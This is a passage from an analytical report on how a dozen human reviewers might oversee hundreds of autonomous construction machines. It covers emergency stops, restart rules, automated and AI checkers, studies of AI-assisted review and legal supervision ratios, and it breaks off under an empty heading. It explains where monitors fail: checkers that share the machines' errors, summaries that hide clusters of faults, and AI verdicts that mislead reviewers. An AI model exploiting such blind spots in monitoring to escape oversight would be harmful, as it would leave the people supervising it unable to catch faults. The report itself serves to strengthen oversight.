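Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop but keeps its power. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, designers are not allowed to use category 2 for a stop in response to danger, presumably because a machine that still has power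 could move again. A haul truck at speed would normally need something like category 1, because it has to keep steering and braking while it slows down.

The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that one person be able to trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and whatever the machine is doing. The stop must not create new hazards or interfere with other protective measures, such as those for releasing a trapped person. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not start the machine.

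For a fleet, the hardest requirement is that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing a stop button. Someone who sees a worker in front of a bulldozer has no time to find out whether a crane across the site is holding a beam. Designers therefore have to consider the consequences in advance, and either give every machine a safe state it can reach without help or limit what each button stops. ISO allows a button to stop only some of a group of linked machines if stopping them all could create extra hazards or affect production unnecessarily. People must be able to tell which machines each button stops.

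### Eight metres before the brakes

ISO also says that an emergency stop must not replace other protection. This matters especially for remote reviewers, who are too slow to be the main protection against collisions. Suppose a machine is moving at 2 metres a second, slightly faster than a brisk walk. The picture and the stop command take one second to travel in total, and the reviewer takes three seconds to notice the danger and react:

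distance before braking = speed × (signal delay + reaction time) = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 metres

The machine then brakes over a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The table compares a remote stop with one triggered by the machine's own sensors, assuming a sensor response time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Before braking, remote reviewer | Before braking, own sensors | Braking distance |
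|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 8 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 20 m | 2.5 m | 6 m |
| 11 m/s (40 km/h) | 44 m | 6 m | 31 m |

A faster link would help only a little. Robotaxi companies mostly report delays well under a second, and even with no delay, the slowest machine in the table would travel 6 metres during the reviewer's three-second reaction time. That reaction time applies only if the reviewer is already watching the right machine. If a collision warning waited in the ordinary queue for 43 seconds, the average in the worked case, the machine would travel another 86 metres.

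A machine's own sensors can also detect an obstacle too late for it to stop. In the 2014 collision with a water cart, the truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. Wet ground makes stopping harder. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a truck that braked heavily on a freshly watered road, slid about 20 metres and came to rest outside its lane. They suggest that emergency braking may not be the best response once a truck is sliding. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2019, an unloaded autonomous truck lost traction as a storm moved through and slid into the path of a loaded one, as AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports.

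Reviewers can slow or stop the trucks before bad weather makes the roads slippery, so they can do more about weather than about an individual near miss. Western Australia's code includes stopping work in bad weather among its primary controls.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls for collisions involving autonomous equipment: mine layout, separation of people from machines, proximity detection, suitable autonomous systems, and isolation of the machines' energy sources. The list does not include a remote person with a stop button.

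### When stopping does harm

Stopping a machine partway through a job can be more dangerous than letting it run for another minute, so a project needs to choose safe states for these situations before work starts.

| Situation | Danger if the machine simply stops | Suitable safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended load | the load swings over people, or falls if the grip loses power | load lowered onto clear ground, or held securely with everyone kept away |
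| Half-finished concrete pour | a weak joint forms in the wrong place and concrete hardens in the pump | pour completed to a planned joint, then the pump cleaned |
| Unsupported excavation | the sides collapse or water rises | people out, machine back from the edge, water pumps running, no entry until the sides are supported |
| Blocked escape route | people can't leave and an ambulance can't get in | machine clear of the route, or ready for someone on site to tow it |

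A machine holding a suspended load may have to stop moving but keep some of its power. ISO notes that equipment such as brakes and magnetic clamps may need to keep working during an emergency stop. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet would drop its load if the stop cut all power, unless the magnet had a backup supply.

When machines are pouring concrete, how soon they should stop depends on the reason. If a reviewer has doubts about a test result, the machines can usually continue to the next planned joint. If the formwork is bulging, they should stop pumping immediately, because a bad joint is better than a collapse. Under the Australian rules on concrete described earlier, an interruption of up to 45 minutes doesn't require a new joint, so a reviewer has some time to investigate.

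An excavation may remain dangerous after every machine has stopped. Someone still has to support the sides or refill the hole, which may require restarting a machine. The fleet stop should not shut off the water pumps, because they protect the excavation even when nobody is digging.

During the San Francisco blackout, a stopped Waymo car blocked a fire truck. A construction project can reduce this risk by marking escape routes on the machines' map and letting a machine cross one only when there is room on the far side. If a person steps in front of the machine halfway across, it still has to stop immediately, and should move clear once the person is safe. The EU rules allow a remote supervisor to stop or start an autonomous machine or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working.

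Pressing an emergency stop doesn't guarantee that a machine will stay where it is. Mining Monthly's *The case of the driverless truck* describes a conventional dump truck whose driver climbed out and used the emergency stop and isolation switch at ground level. The truck then rolled forward about 50 metres because, according to the regulator, the driver had not parked it in a stable position. The definition of a safe state for an autonomous truck should therefore cover where it stands as well as whether its power is off.

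### Who may stop and who may restart

Anyone on site should be able to stop a machine. At Wilpinjong, any worker may now use the portable device to do so for any reason. Relying on a call to the control room is riskier because the machine keeps moving during the call. A call stopped the autonomous drill that crossed its boundary in 2018, but drills move slowly. A truck travelling at 40 km/h would have covered the last 15 metres to the other drill in less than 1.5 seconds.

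Restarting needs stricter rules, as a near miss in late 2019 showed, when two haul trucks moved off as workers tried to board them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* explains that the trucks were in "exception" mode, a pause that ends automatically when its cause disappears. They were safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers didn't notice the lights. Two horn blasts warned the workers before the trucks moved. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communications problems may have made the workers less alert to the danger.

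Automatic restarts, like those at the Naruse Dam, are useful after routine stops, because reviewers on a project with 300 machines would be overloaded if they had to approve every restart. A reasonable rule is to let a machine restart automatically only if it stopped for an obstacle and its own sensors can confirm that the obstacle has gone. If a person triggered the stop, or someone needs to approach the machine, it should stay suspended until a reviewer and someone on site both confirm that it can move.

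Before restarting a stopped machine, workers should check that other machines can detect it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that in 2018, a worker restarted a stopped autonomous truck by hand and drove it into the path of another. The first truck's system hadn't started broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the worker.

Sometimes people have to override a stop to recover a machine. Wilpinjong's bulldozers now stop automatically within 20 metres of the point on which the excavator turns. The operator can override this for 30 seconds to retrieve a bulldozer. The time limit is a good feature because nobody has to remember to switch the protection back on.

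### False stops and the cost of caution

People are more likely to press the button if a mistake wastes little time. If a false alarm stopped all 300 machines in the worked case, the reviewers would again need 100 minutes to clear the queue at four minutes per restart, and the fleet would lose 260 machine-hours. If it stopped only a zone of 25 machines, the reviewers could restart them in 12 minutes, and the loss would be 2.6 machine-hours. The zone has a twelfth of the machines but loses only a hundredth of the machine-hours, because the queue for a reviewer is much shorter.

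At an invented cost of £100 per machine-hour, the fleet stop costs £26,000 and the zone stop £260. If an accident would cost £2 million, stopping the fleet is worthwhile even if only about one stop in 77 prevents an accident. For the zone stop, about one in 7,700 is enough. People would probably start ignoring the alarm long before the 7,700th stop, so the project should still investigate false alarms and fix their causes.

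After a fleet stop, reviewers should first restart pumps and machines blocking escape routes. A concrete pump at the end of a 100-minute queue would wait far longer than the 45-minute limit.

Stopping a large operation can be very expensive. In July 2026, the mining company Impala Platinum closed its entire Rustenburg operation in South Africa for five days after two fatal accidents involving underground locomotives. The locomotives weren't autonomous, but they had devices that were supposed to cut the drive when two of them came close together. Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026) calls such a drastic response highly unusual and lists its costs, including lost production, wages and restarting the mine. At the company's annual production target, five days of output is about 23,000 ounces of platinum and related metals.

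Impala Platinum's managers had two fatal accidents to justify the closure. A reviewer who only suspects a fault will find it much harder to justify a stop, especially if managers judge reviewers by production. The project should therefore make clear in advance that it won't punish anyone for a false stop made in good faith. When there is no immediate danger, managers can also limit the disruption by letting reviewers withdraw permission for new tasks while they investigate.

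Drills give people practice at stopping machines and show whether the controls work. Western Australia's code recommends discussion exercises and drills involving everyone on site, with a debriefing soon afterwards. A project could hold its fleet-stop drills at the end of a shift, when the machines are about to stop anyway. Even if all 300 machines stopped correctly in one drill, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, or three machines in 300. Ten such drills without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.1%, as long as the equipment didn't change. Some drills should cut a machine's connection, because pressing the button doesn't test whether the machine stops automatically when it loses contact.

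### What a kill switch cannot do

A kill switch only helps if the operator knows something is wrong. At Wilpinjong, the remote operator could override any bulldozer at any time but didn't know that one had collided with an excavator. The excavator's positioning equipment was broken, so it didn't appear on the control system, and the bank of earth that should have separated the two machines was missing.

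Stopping the machines also doesn't undo finished work. If 0.1% of decisions in the worked case are faulty, reviewers using the random sample described earlier take between three and four shifts, on average, to find the first fault. By then, the machines have made about 100 faulty decisions. A fleet stop prevents more, but the contractor still has to find and repair these, and may need some of the same machines to dig them out.

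## Can automated checkers extend what a dozen reviewers can oversee?

In the worked case, random checks find a fault only every three or four shifts, whereas software can examine all 30,000 recorded decisions every shift. An automated checker that catches 90% of faults would find 27 of the 30, but it would also give the reviewers about 300 false alarms to investigate. A checker that relies on the same data as the machines can also repeat their mistakes.

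### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checkers compare a number with a fixed limit. An excavator may not dig within five metres of a gas main, a crane may not lift more than its rated load, and the bottom of a trench must lie within a set distance of the design level. Software can apply these limits to every decision before the machine acts, as strictly in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe an engineering system in which trained models propose actions and a separate rules engine tests each important one against hard limits. Breaking a limit is a veto, so good results elsewhere can't compensate for it. (They work for the company that develops the system.)

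This check confirms only that the recorded number meets the limit. If the map shows the gas main two metres from its actual position, an excavator can stay far enough away on the map and still get too close to the pipe. Fixed limits also can't catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a digging order that undermines a wall.

Independent measurement examines the work itself. For example, a survey drone can measure the finished ground and compare it with the design. This can reveal a faulty depth sensor on an excavator even when the excavator's records look perfect. But the drone measures only the surface, so it can't detect loose soil underneath, and a drone with an error of 3 cm isn't accurate enough to check whether a floor is within a 2 cm tolerance.

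A separate instrument also isn't always independent. Suppose the excavators and the drone take their heights from the same reference station, and someone has entered its height 5 cm too high. The excavators will dig to the wrong level, and the drone's survey will show that level as correct. A surveyor using a different reference point would find the error.

The third kind of checker is an AI system that reads records and ranks or summarises them for people. It can handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a foreman's message about water in a trench contradicts a form that describes the trench as dry. It can flag possible problems, but the absence of a flag doesn't establish that the work is sound.

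*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested this kind of reading by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. At four minutes each, checking those comments would take 2,048 minutes, more than the 1,840 spare minutes in the worked case.

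Omissions matter on a building site too, as the missing inspection forms at Hung Hom showed. A fixed rule can detect many of them better than an AI reader can, by comparing the records with a list of everything the project requires. It can't detect that something is missing if nobody thought to put it on the list.

### 327 alerts for 27 faults

Suppose the checker in the worked case catches 90% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

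alerts = 30 × 0.90 + 29,970 × 0.01 = 27 + 300 = 327

The checker helps reviewers find many more faults, even though only one alert in 12 is real. At four minutes each, the alerts take 1,308 of the reviewers' 1,840 spare minutes each shift, which leaves time for 133 random checks. Without the checker, the reviewers could make 460 random checks, but they would come across only 0.46 faults on average. If reviewers recognise 70% of the faults they see, they find about 19 per shift with the checker and about one every three shifts without it.

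False alarms matter more than one might expect at a rate of 1%, because there are so many sound decisions. The next table keeps the catch rate at 90%.

| Sound decisions wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share that are real | Minutes needed | Random checks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 47% | 228 | 403 |
| 0.5% | 177 | 15% | 708 | 283 |
| 1% | 327 | 8% | 1,308 | 133 |
| 2% | 626 | 4% | 2,504 | none, and 664 minutes short |

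In practice, the catch rate would not stay the same. Many checkers score each decision and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* makes this point about software that sorts breast scans for radiologists. Reported cuts in reading work range from 38% to 63%, and the review attributes the saving to the operator's choice of threshold, not to the technology. A supplier who advertises a 90% catch rate should therefore give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

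Breast screening also provides figures on false alarms. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that 18% of women called back had cancer in a German study with AI support, 28% in a Swedish trial and 34% in Denmark's national programme. These figures measure radiologists' decisions made with AI support, so the software's raw alerts may have been less accurate.

They are higher than the 8% in the worked case partly because cancer is more common among the women screened than faults are among the machines' decisions. If six decisions in 1,000 were faulty instead of one, the same checker would send 460 alerts, and 35% would be real. So as the machines make fewer faulty decisions, each alert becomes less likely to be real, even if the checker stays the same.

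### Mistakes the checker shares with the machines

So far the calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any fault. Suppose the shift contains ten extra faults, all because the rollers' software misclassifies a dry crust as firm soil. The checker's developers trained it on records from the same rollers, so it makes the same error and flags none of the ten.

Only random checks and independent measurement can find these faults. The checker takes up reviewers' time, reducing their random checks from 460 to 133 per shift. This lowers their chance of drawing at least one of the ten faults in a shift from 14% to 4%, and lengthens the average wait to draw one from about seven shifts to 23.

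Even then, a reviewer who sees only the roller's stiffness readings might approve the decision. Test holes would be much more likely to reveal the problem. If a tenth of the embankment were still loose under the crust, 20 randomly placed holes would have an 88% chance of hitting at least one loose patch.

A natural response is to add a second checker from another supplier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this might help when the checkers are language models. They had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers also estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group whose errors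 overlap:

equivalent independent judges = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The main group had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two different sets of instructions. The judges' average correlation was 0.21, making the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

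In the worked case, one checker misses three of the 30 faults. If a second checker made independent errors, both would miss only 0.3 faults on average. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 1.8. If their false alarms overlapped to the same degree and reviewers investigated everything that either checker flagged, there would be about 458 alerts, and investigating them would take almost all of the 1,840 minutes. The project would find roughly one more fault per shift and have no time for random checks. The correlation comes from a very different task, but the example shows why adding a second checker may help less than expected.

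Other studies find that AI systems make some of the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

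Evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer have more errors in common, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between companies as within one. They also found that weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones, but a mixed group of 11 models gave more accurate majority verdicts than the three leading models from different companies on only one of two sets of questions.

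Checkers are probably made more independent by giving them different evidence than by buying different software. If a stiffness log is wrong, two AI systems that rely on it could both miss the error, but a density test could reveal it.

### What a summary leaves out

Layers of supervising software can also reduce what people must follow. In the worked case, 12 coordinating systems might each direct 25 machines. One more system above them would settle conflicts and report to the reviewers. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a three-layer version that has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

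*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes how a person might supervise such a system. The person states a goal, and a coordinating agent divides it into smaller goals and assigns them to other agents. A verifier checks the results against conditions set at the start. The screen shows progress towards each goal and highlights conflicts, but hides individual tasks until the person opens them. If there is a conflict, only the affected part of the work pauses. This design seems sensible for a reviewer with 25 machines, but Zhou had not yet tested it with users.

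A summary is meant to hide detail, so the project has to decide which details are safe to hide. OrchVis scores each goal by adding the share of hard conditions it meets to a weighted share of the soft ones. If a foundation has 20 hard conditions and the soft ones have a weight of 0.2, it scores 1.0 when it meets every hard condition but no soft ones. It scores higher, at 1.15, when it meets every soft condition but fails one hard condition, even if that condition is the strength of the ground. OrchVis also reports whether a goal has been achieved, and a reviewer would need to see that result first.

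Averages also hide clusters of errors. A report that 99.9% of decisions were sound could describe 30 small errors scattered across the site or 30 errors in the same wall. "No failed tests" could mean that every test passed or that no tests were run. A summary may also omit a conflict that the coordinating systems resolved between themselves, for instance by moving a haul road closer to an excavation.

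These problems get worse with more layers, because each layer summarises the summaries below it. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between AI agents can drift into forms that people can't read, and that early errors in a long plan affect every later step. Every statement in a summary should therefore link to the original records, and reviewers should trace some statements back. If each of the 12 zones produced a summary every two hours and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 300 minutes per shift. With one checker sending 327 alerts, reviewers would then have time for only 58 random checks.

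### Does AI help make reviewers more accurate?

All of this depends on what reviewers do with the alerts and summaries. The closest experiment to the worked case is about debt claims in Los Angeles, where court attorneys also have about four minutes for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 claims that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

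They then asked 66 law students to review similar cases. Students who saw an AI system's recommendation on each legal requirement, with supporting quotations from the file, were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. The system helped most when the evidence was scattered over many pages. When students only had to compare the amounts in two documents, it saved time but barely improved accuracy. Both groups missed half of the few cases with a broken chain of ownership. Students sometimes followed wrong recommendations but corrected most of them. They had up to ten minutes per case, so attorneys with four minutes might benefit more or less.

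In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check whether AI-written sentences were true. An AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 15% of sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning together made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

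The best results came from a majority vote among several people, but the worked case doesn't have enough reviewer time for that. If three reviewers examined each of the 327 alerts, they would need 3,924 minutes in total. Once people had improved with practice, the evidence also no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

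Sending people the cases where the AI is least confident works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with 1,586 questions on many subjects and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, partly because its confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions with the lowest confidence, seeing the AI's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of this gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed. The participants were not specialists, though, and a ground engineer might do better with questions about soil.

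A medical trial suggests that a good AI system doesn't necessarily make its user good too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial, in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court files (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |
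| Doubtful factual claims (Jain and colleagues) | 69% | 60% | 73%, evidence only |
| Hard questions on many subjects (Xu and colleagues) | 28% | 38% | 38% |
| Written medical cases (Sánchez) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

AI help seems to work best when it gives people something they can verify quickly, such as a quotation, but presentation also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two ways of helping people match illegal content to the right law. One was a conventional explanation, and the other was "evaluative" help, which typically sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high with evaluative help, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from four to 28. This is another reason to show reviewers the survey and the drawing before the machine's conclusion.

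### Growing with the fleet

Supporters of automated checking can argue that nothing else will keep up. Giving every decision four minutes of human attention would take 286 reviewers for 300 machines and about 571 for 600. Since no contractor will hire that many, the realistic alternative to a checker is to leave more than 98% of decisions unexamined. Human checks are also far from perfect, as the Los Angeles court files show.

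The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best evidence for this view. Sánchez reports that with AI support, cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. But the software mostly replaced the second of two human readers, so a person still looked at every scan. In the worked case, nobody would look at most of the decisions the checker didn't flag.

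Critics can reply that people can't follow the checker any more than they can follow the machines, so using it only shifts their trust from one to the other. A reviewer who has examined 1.5% of decisions at least knows that the rest are unexamined. After a checker has processed all 30,000, the 29,673 it didn't flag look safe, but the reviewer can't tell whether they are. Adding another AI system to check the first repeats the problem, because the reviewer can't tell whether that system is right either.

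Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to notice the checker's mistakes. In one study that Sánchez describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted bowel examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused the fall. Sánchez also describes a system for predicting sepsis that was already in use when an outside test found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

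The critics' argument is strongest against AI systems that read records. Checkers that use fixed limits or measurements don't require the same trust, because people can read the limit or repeat the measurement. People can't examine everything, as the supporters say, but a checker saves reviewers less time than the supporters suggest. In the worked case, the checker finds many more faults but doesn't answer help requests or approve foundations. Each machine takes about four minutes of reviewers' time per shift for help requests, 6.7 minutes for approvals and 4.4 minutes for alerts. At that rate, twelve reviewers could oversee at most 335 machines, with no time for random checks.

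To oversee many more machines, the project would also have to cut the time reviewers spend on those other tasks. If AI help made approvals 26% faster, as it did for the law students, and false alarms fell to 0.1%, the limit would rise to about 520 machines. This is only a rough guess, because approving a foundation is not much like reading a debt claim.

Before relying on any checker, the project should test it with planted faults from its own site. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for faults of that type is probably between 82% and 95%. Random checks are much too slow, because reviewers would need about 30,000 of them without finding a missed fault to show that the checker misses no more than about three per shift. At 133 checks per shift, that would take about 225 shifts.

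However, planted faults test only for problems that people have thought of, and Litvak cautions that they may not resemble real faults. The project should therefore reserve time for random checks and test holes, and reviewers should not spend that time on alerts. If there are too many alerts, reviewers should drop the lowest-ranked ones first.

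## What does the law require, and should it fix a ratio?

Based on the figures so far, twelve reviewers could oversee at most about 335 machines, but a contractor who gave them 600 would probably not exceed any legal limit on how many machines one person may supervise. Such limits exist mainly for autonomous taxis and small drones. The rules for construction equipment mostly describe what a supervisor must be able to see and do, and some of the most important have not yet taken effect.

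### China's three cars per safety officer

The closest thing to a legal oversight ratio is in the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Companies may run taxis without a driver or safety officer on board in designated areas if the city government approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. The remote officers must know traffic law and the local routes, be able to take control of a car in an emergency, and retrain whenever the driving software changes. Buses must still carry a driver or safety officer, and in principle freight trucks must too.

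This limit may never have been firm. The guidelines are a trial version, and the Georgetown University centre that translated them had found no final version by October 2025. The guidelines also fit today's robotaxis badly, because they allow remote officers only for "fully autonomous" vehicles, which in China's classification can drive anywhere a person could. Current robotaxis are one level down, at Level 4, so they need no driver but work only in certain areas and conditions. Read literally, the guidelines require each of them to carry a safety officer, yet Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* describes passengers in Beijing already riding with an empty driver's seat.

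Companies now report much higher ratios. WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from ten a year earlier, and its competitor Pony.ai has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Both companies operate abroad as well as in China, so these figures don't prove that Chinese regulators have dropped the limit. Human Progress reprints a newsletter's claim that the requirement "has since loosened", but the newsletter doesn't cite an amendment. Cities may have acted before the ministry did. Shenzhen revised its law on autonomous vehicles in May 2026, and Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes the law's treatment of Level 4 vehicles as the main change.

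The job has changed along with the ratio. On Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said that remote assistants give high-level guidance and do not control the car. The ministry's safety officers, by contrast, had to be ready to take over. A standby driver for three cars does a different job from an adviser for 20, so we can infer little about one from a law that limits the other.

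### Drones and building sites

American law sets a stricter limit for small drones. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules allows a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Companies that stage drone light shows get waivers that allow one pilot to control hundreds. A contractor who wants three survey drones in the air at once needs three pilots or a waiver.

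In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Software would do most of the flying, and a flight coordinator would oversee it. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a surveying company could have 25 drones active at once and a delivery company 100. These caps apply to the company's fleet and don't set how many drones each coordinator may oversee. Until a final version of Part 108 takes effect, a company that wants one person to fly several drones still needs a waiver.

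Building regulators have long set staffing levels for supervising construction work. Singapore requires a registered architect or engineer to supervise structural work, with site supervisors working under that person. The number of site supervisors and their qualifications depend on the size of the job, and critical structural work needs closer supervision than the rest. Hong Kong's *Code of Practice for Site Supervision* (2009) is more detailed. It has five grades of "technically competent person", T1 to T5, and sets how many of each a project needs and how often they must inspect, according to the type and complexity of the work.

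These codes suit an engineering project better than a rule based on the number of machines, because they require more people for a difficult foundation than for a simple one. But they were written for supervisors who can walk over and look, and it isn't clear how far someone watching by camera from 400 km away would count as present. The codes also can't guarantee careful inspection. Hong Kong had detailed supervision requirements when the Hung Hom inspections went undocumented.

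### Rules that describe the result

China's newest rule, a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving, contains no known ratio of people to machines. It was announced in August 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified human driver, and the company is responsible for safety management and testing, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026). electrive's *China introduces new regulations for autonomous driving* (2026) reported that an earlier draft required Level 4 vehicles to operate without human intervention but permitted remote assistance. The standard covers M- and N-category vehicles, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). These are road vehicles for passengers and goods, so the standard does not cover excavators.

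The EU's Machinery Regulation does cover excavators, and applies from 20 January 2027. It is written on the assumption that nobody will watch an autonomous machine all the time. It defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent monitoring through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited commands. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and must warn of any danger that requires a person to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is not active.

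A manufacturer could meet these requirements and sell 300 machines to a contractor that has only one supervisor for them. The regulation governs the design of machines for the EU market, while staffing falls under the employer's general duty to keep work safe. It is also unclear how the regulation would treat remote assistance, such as telling a truck that it may drive past a rock. The regulation allows a supervisor to stop or start a machine or move it to safety, and remote assistance of this kind is arguably none of these.

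The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing good oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets a minimum number of people only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

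According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI inside regulated products. In the Act's original text, this included AI that performs a safety function in a machine, if the machine needs certification by an outside body. An excavator's software for detecting people could qualify, whereas software that only schedules trucks probably would not. But the overlap with the Machinery Regulation was contentious during negotiations over the amendments, so the original text may not show which machines the Act now covers.

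ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earthmoving and mining machines, covers the machines and the positioning, communications and control systems they depend on. It calls for a risk assessment and leaves staffing to that assessment. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

Japan's infrastructure ministry issued safety rules for automated construction in March 2024, which rely largely on keeping people out of the areas where the machines work. Four months later, 出石 and 浜本 still wrote that automated construction had no law or manual to follow, so Kajima wrote its own rules for each site. 出石 and 浜本 wanted legislation or guidelines, and a system for establishing who is responsible after an accident. The ministry can help by issuing guidelines, but guidelines can't settle liability.

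| Rule | Number of people | Applies to an autonomous excavator? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's trial guidelines | one per three driverless taxis | no | trial version from 2023 |
| China's driving standard | none known | no | takes effect 1 July 2027 |
| US Part 107 | one pilot per drone | no | in force, with waivers |
| Hong Kong's supervision code | depends on the work | covers the work, not the machine | in force |
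| EU Machinery Regulation | none | yes | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | none, except for some biometric checks | possibly its safety software | 2 August 2028 for products |
| ISO 17757 | none | yes | voluntary |
| Japan's safety rules | none | yes | guidance since March 2024 |

Other high-risk industries have moved in the same direction. Grosvenor and colleagues compared guidance for AI in nuclear power, aviation and space, and found five shared requirements, including an independent check on every important action and a person who can override the system. None of the five sets a staffing level. Some of the guidance is only proposed, and the company behind the comparison sells a product designed to meet these requirements.

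### The case for a number

A fixed ratio is easy to enforce. An inspector can walk into a control room, count the people and the machines, and know within minutes whether the company is complying, without anyone having to agree on what counts as a request for help.

A legal limit on the number of vehicles per operator would also prevent companies from raising the ratio to save money before the evidence justifies it. WeRide plans to have 2,600 taxis. It would need 260 operators on duty with one for every ten taxis, but only 65 with one for every 40. Elektroniktidningen points out that no robotaxi business is profitable yet, so companies have a strong reason to keep assigning more taxis to each operator.

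The right number is hard to choose. WeRide has 40 vehicles per operator overall but only three in Saudi Arabia. If both ratios are right, a limit of three would waste most of its operators' time elsewhere, and a limit of 40 would allow far too few operators in Saudi Arabia. On an engineering project, the right ratio can vary this much within a week. The same reviewer might manage 25 trucks on a dry haul road but fewer than ten after heavy rain.

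A strict limit could make oversight worse. If each car needed help once in ten hours, an officer with three cars would get a request about every three hours and 20 minutes. Someone with so little to do is likely to stop paying attention, as Mackworth's observers did. The company could also meet the ratio by hiring cheap staff who can't judge what they see. China's guidelines require training to prevent this, but training is harder to check than the number of staff.

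Fixed ratios may serve other purposes too. The newsletter that Human Progress reprints attributes China's limit partly to the fear of putting millions of taxi drivers out of work. That may be a good reason for a policy, but it is not evidence of how many machines a person can safely supervise. This motive also suggests that the limit will come under pressure as fleets grow. Goldman Sachs forecasts about a million robotaxis worldwide in 2030, according to Global Times. At one officer for every three vehicles, that fleet would need about 333,000 officers on duty at any time.

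### The case for a result

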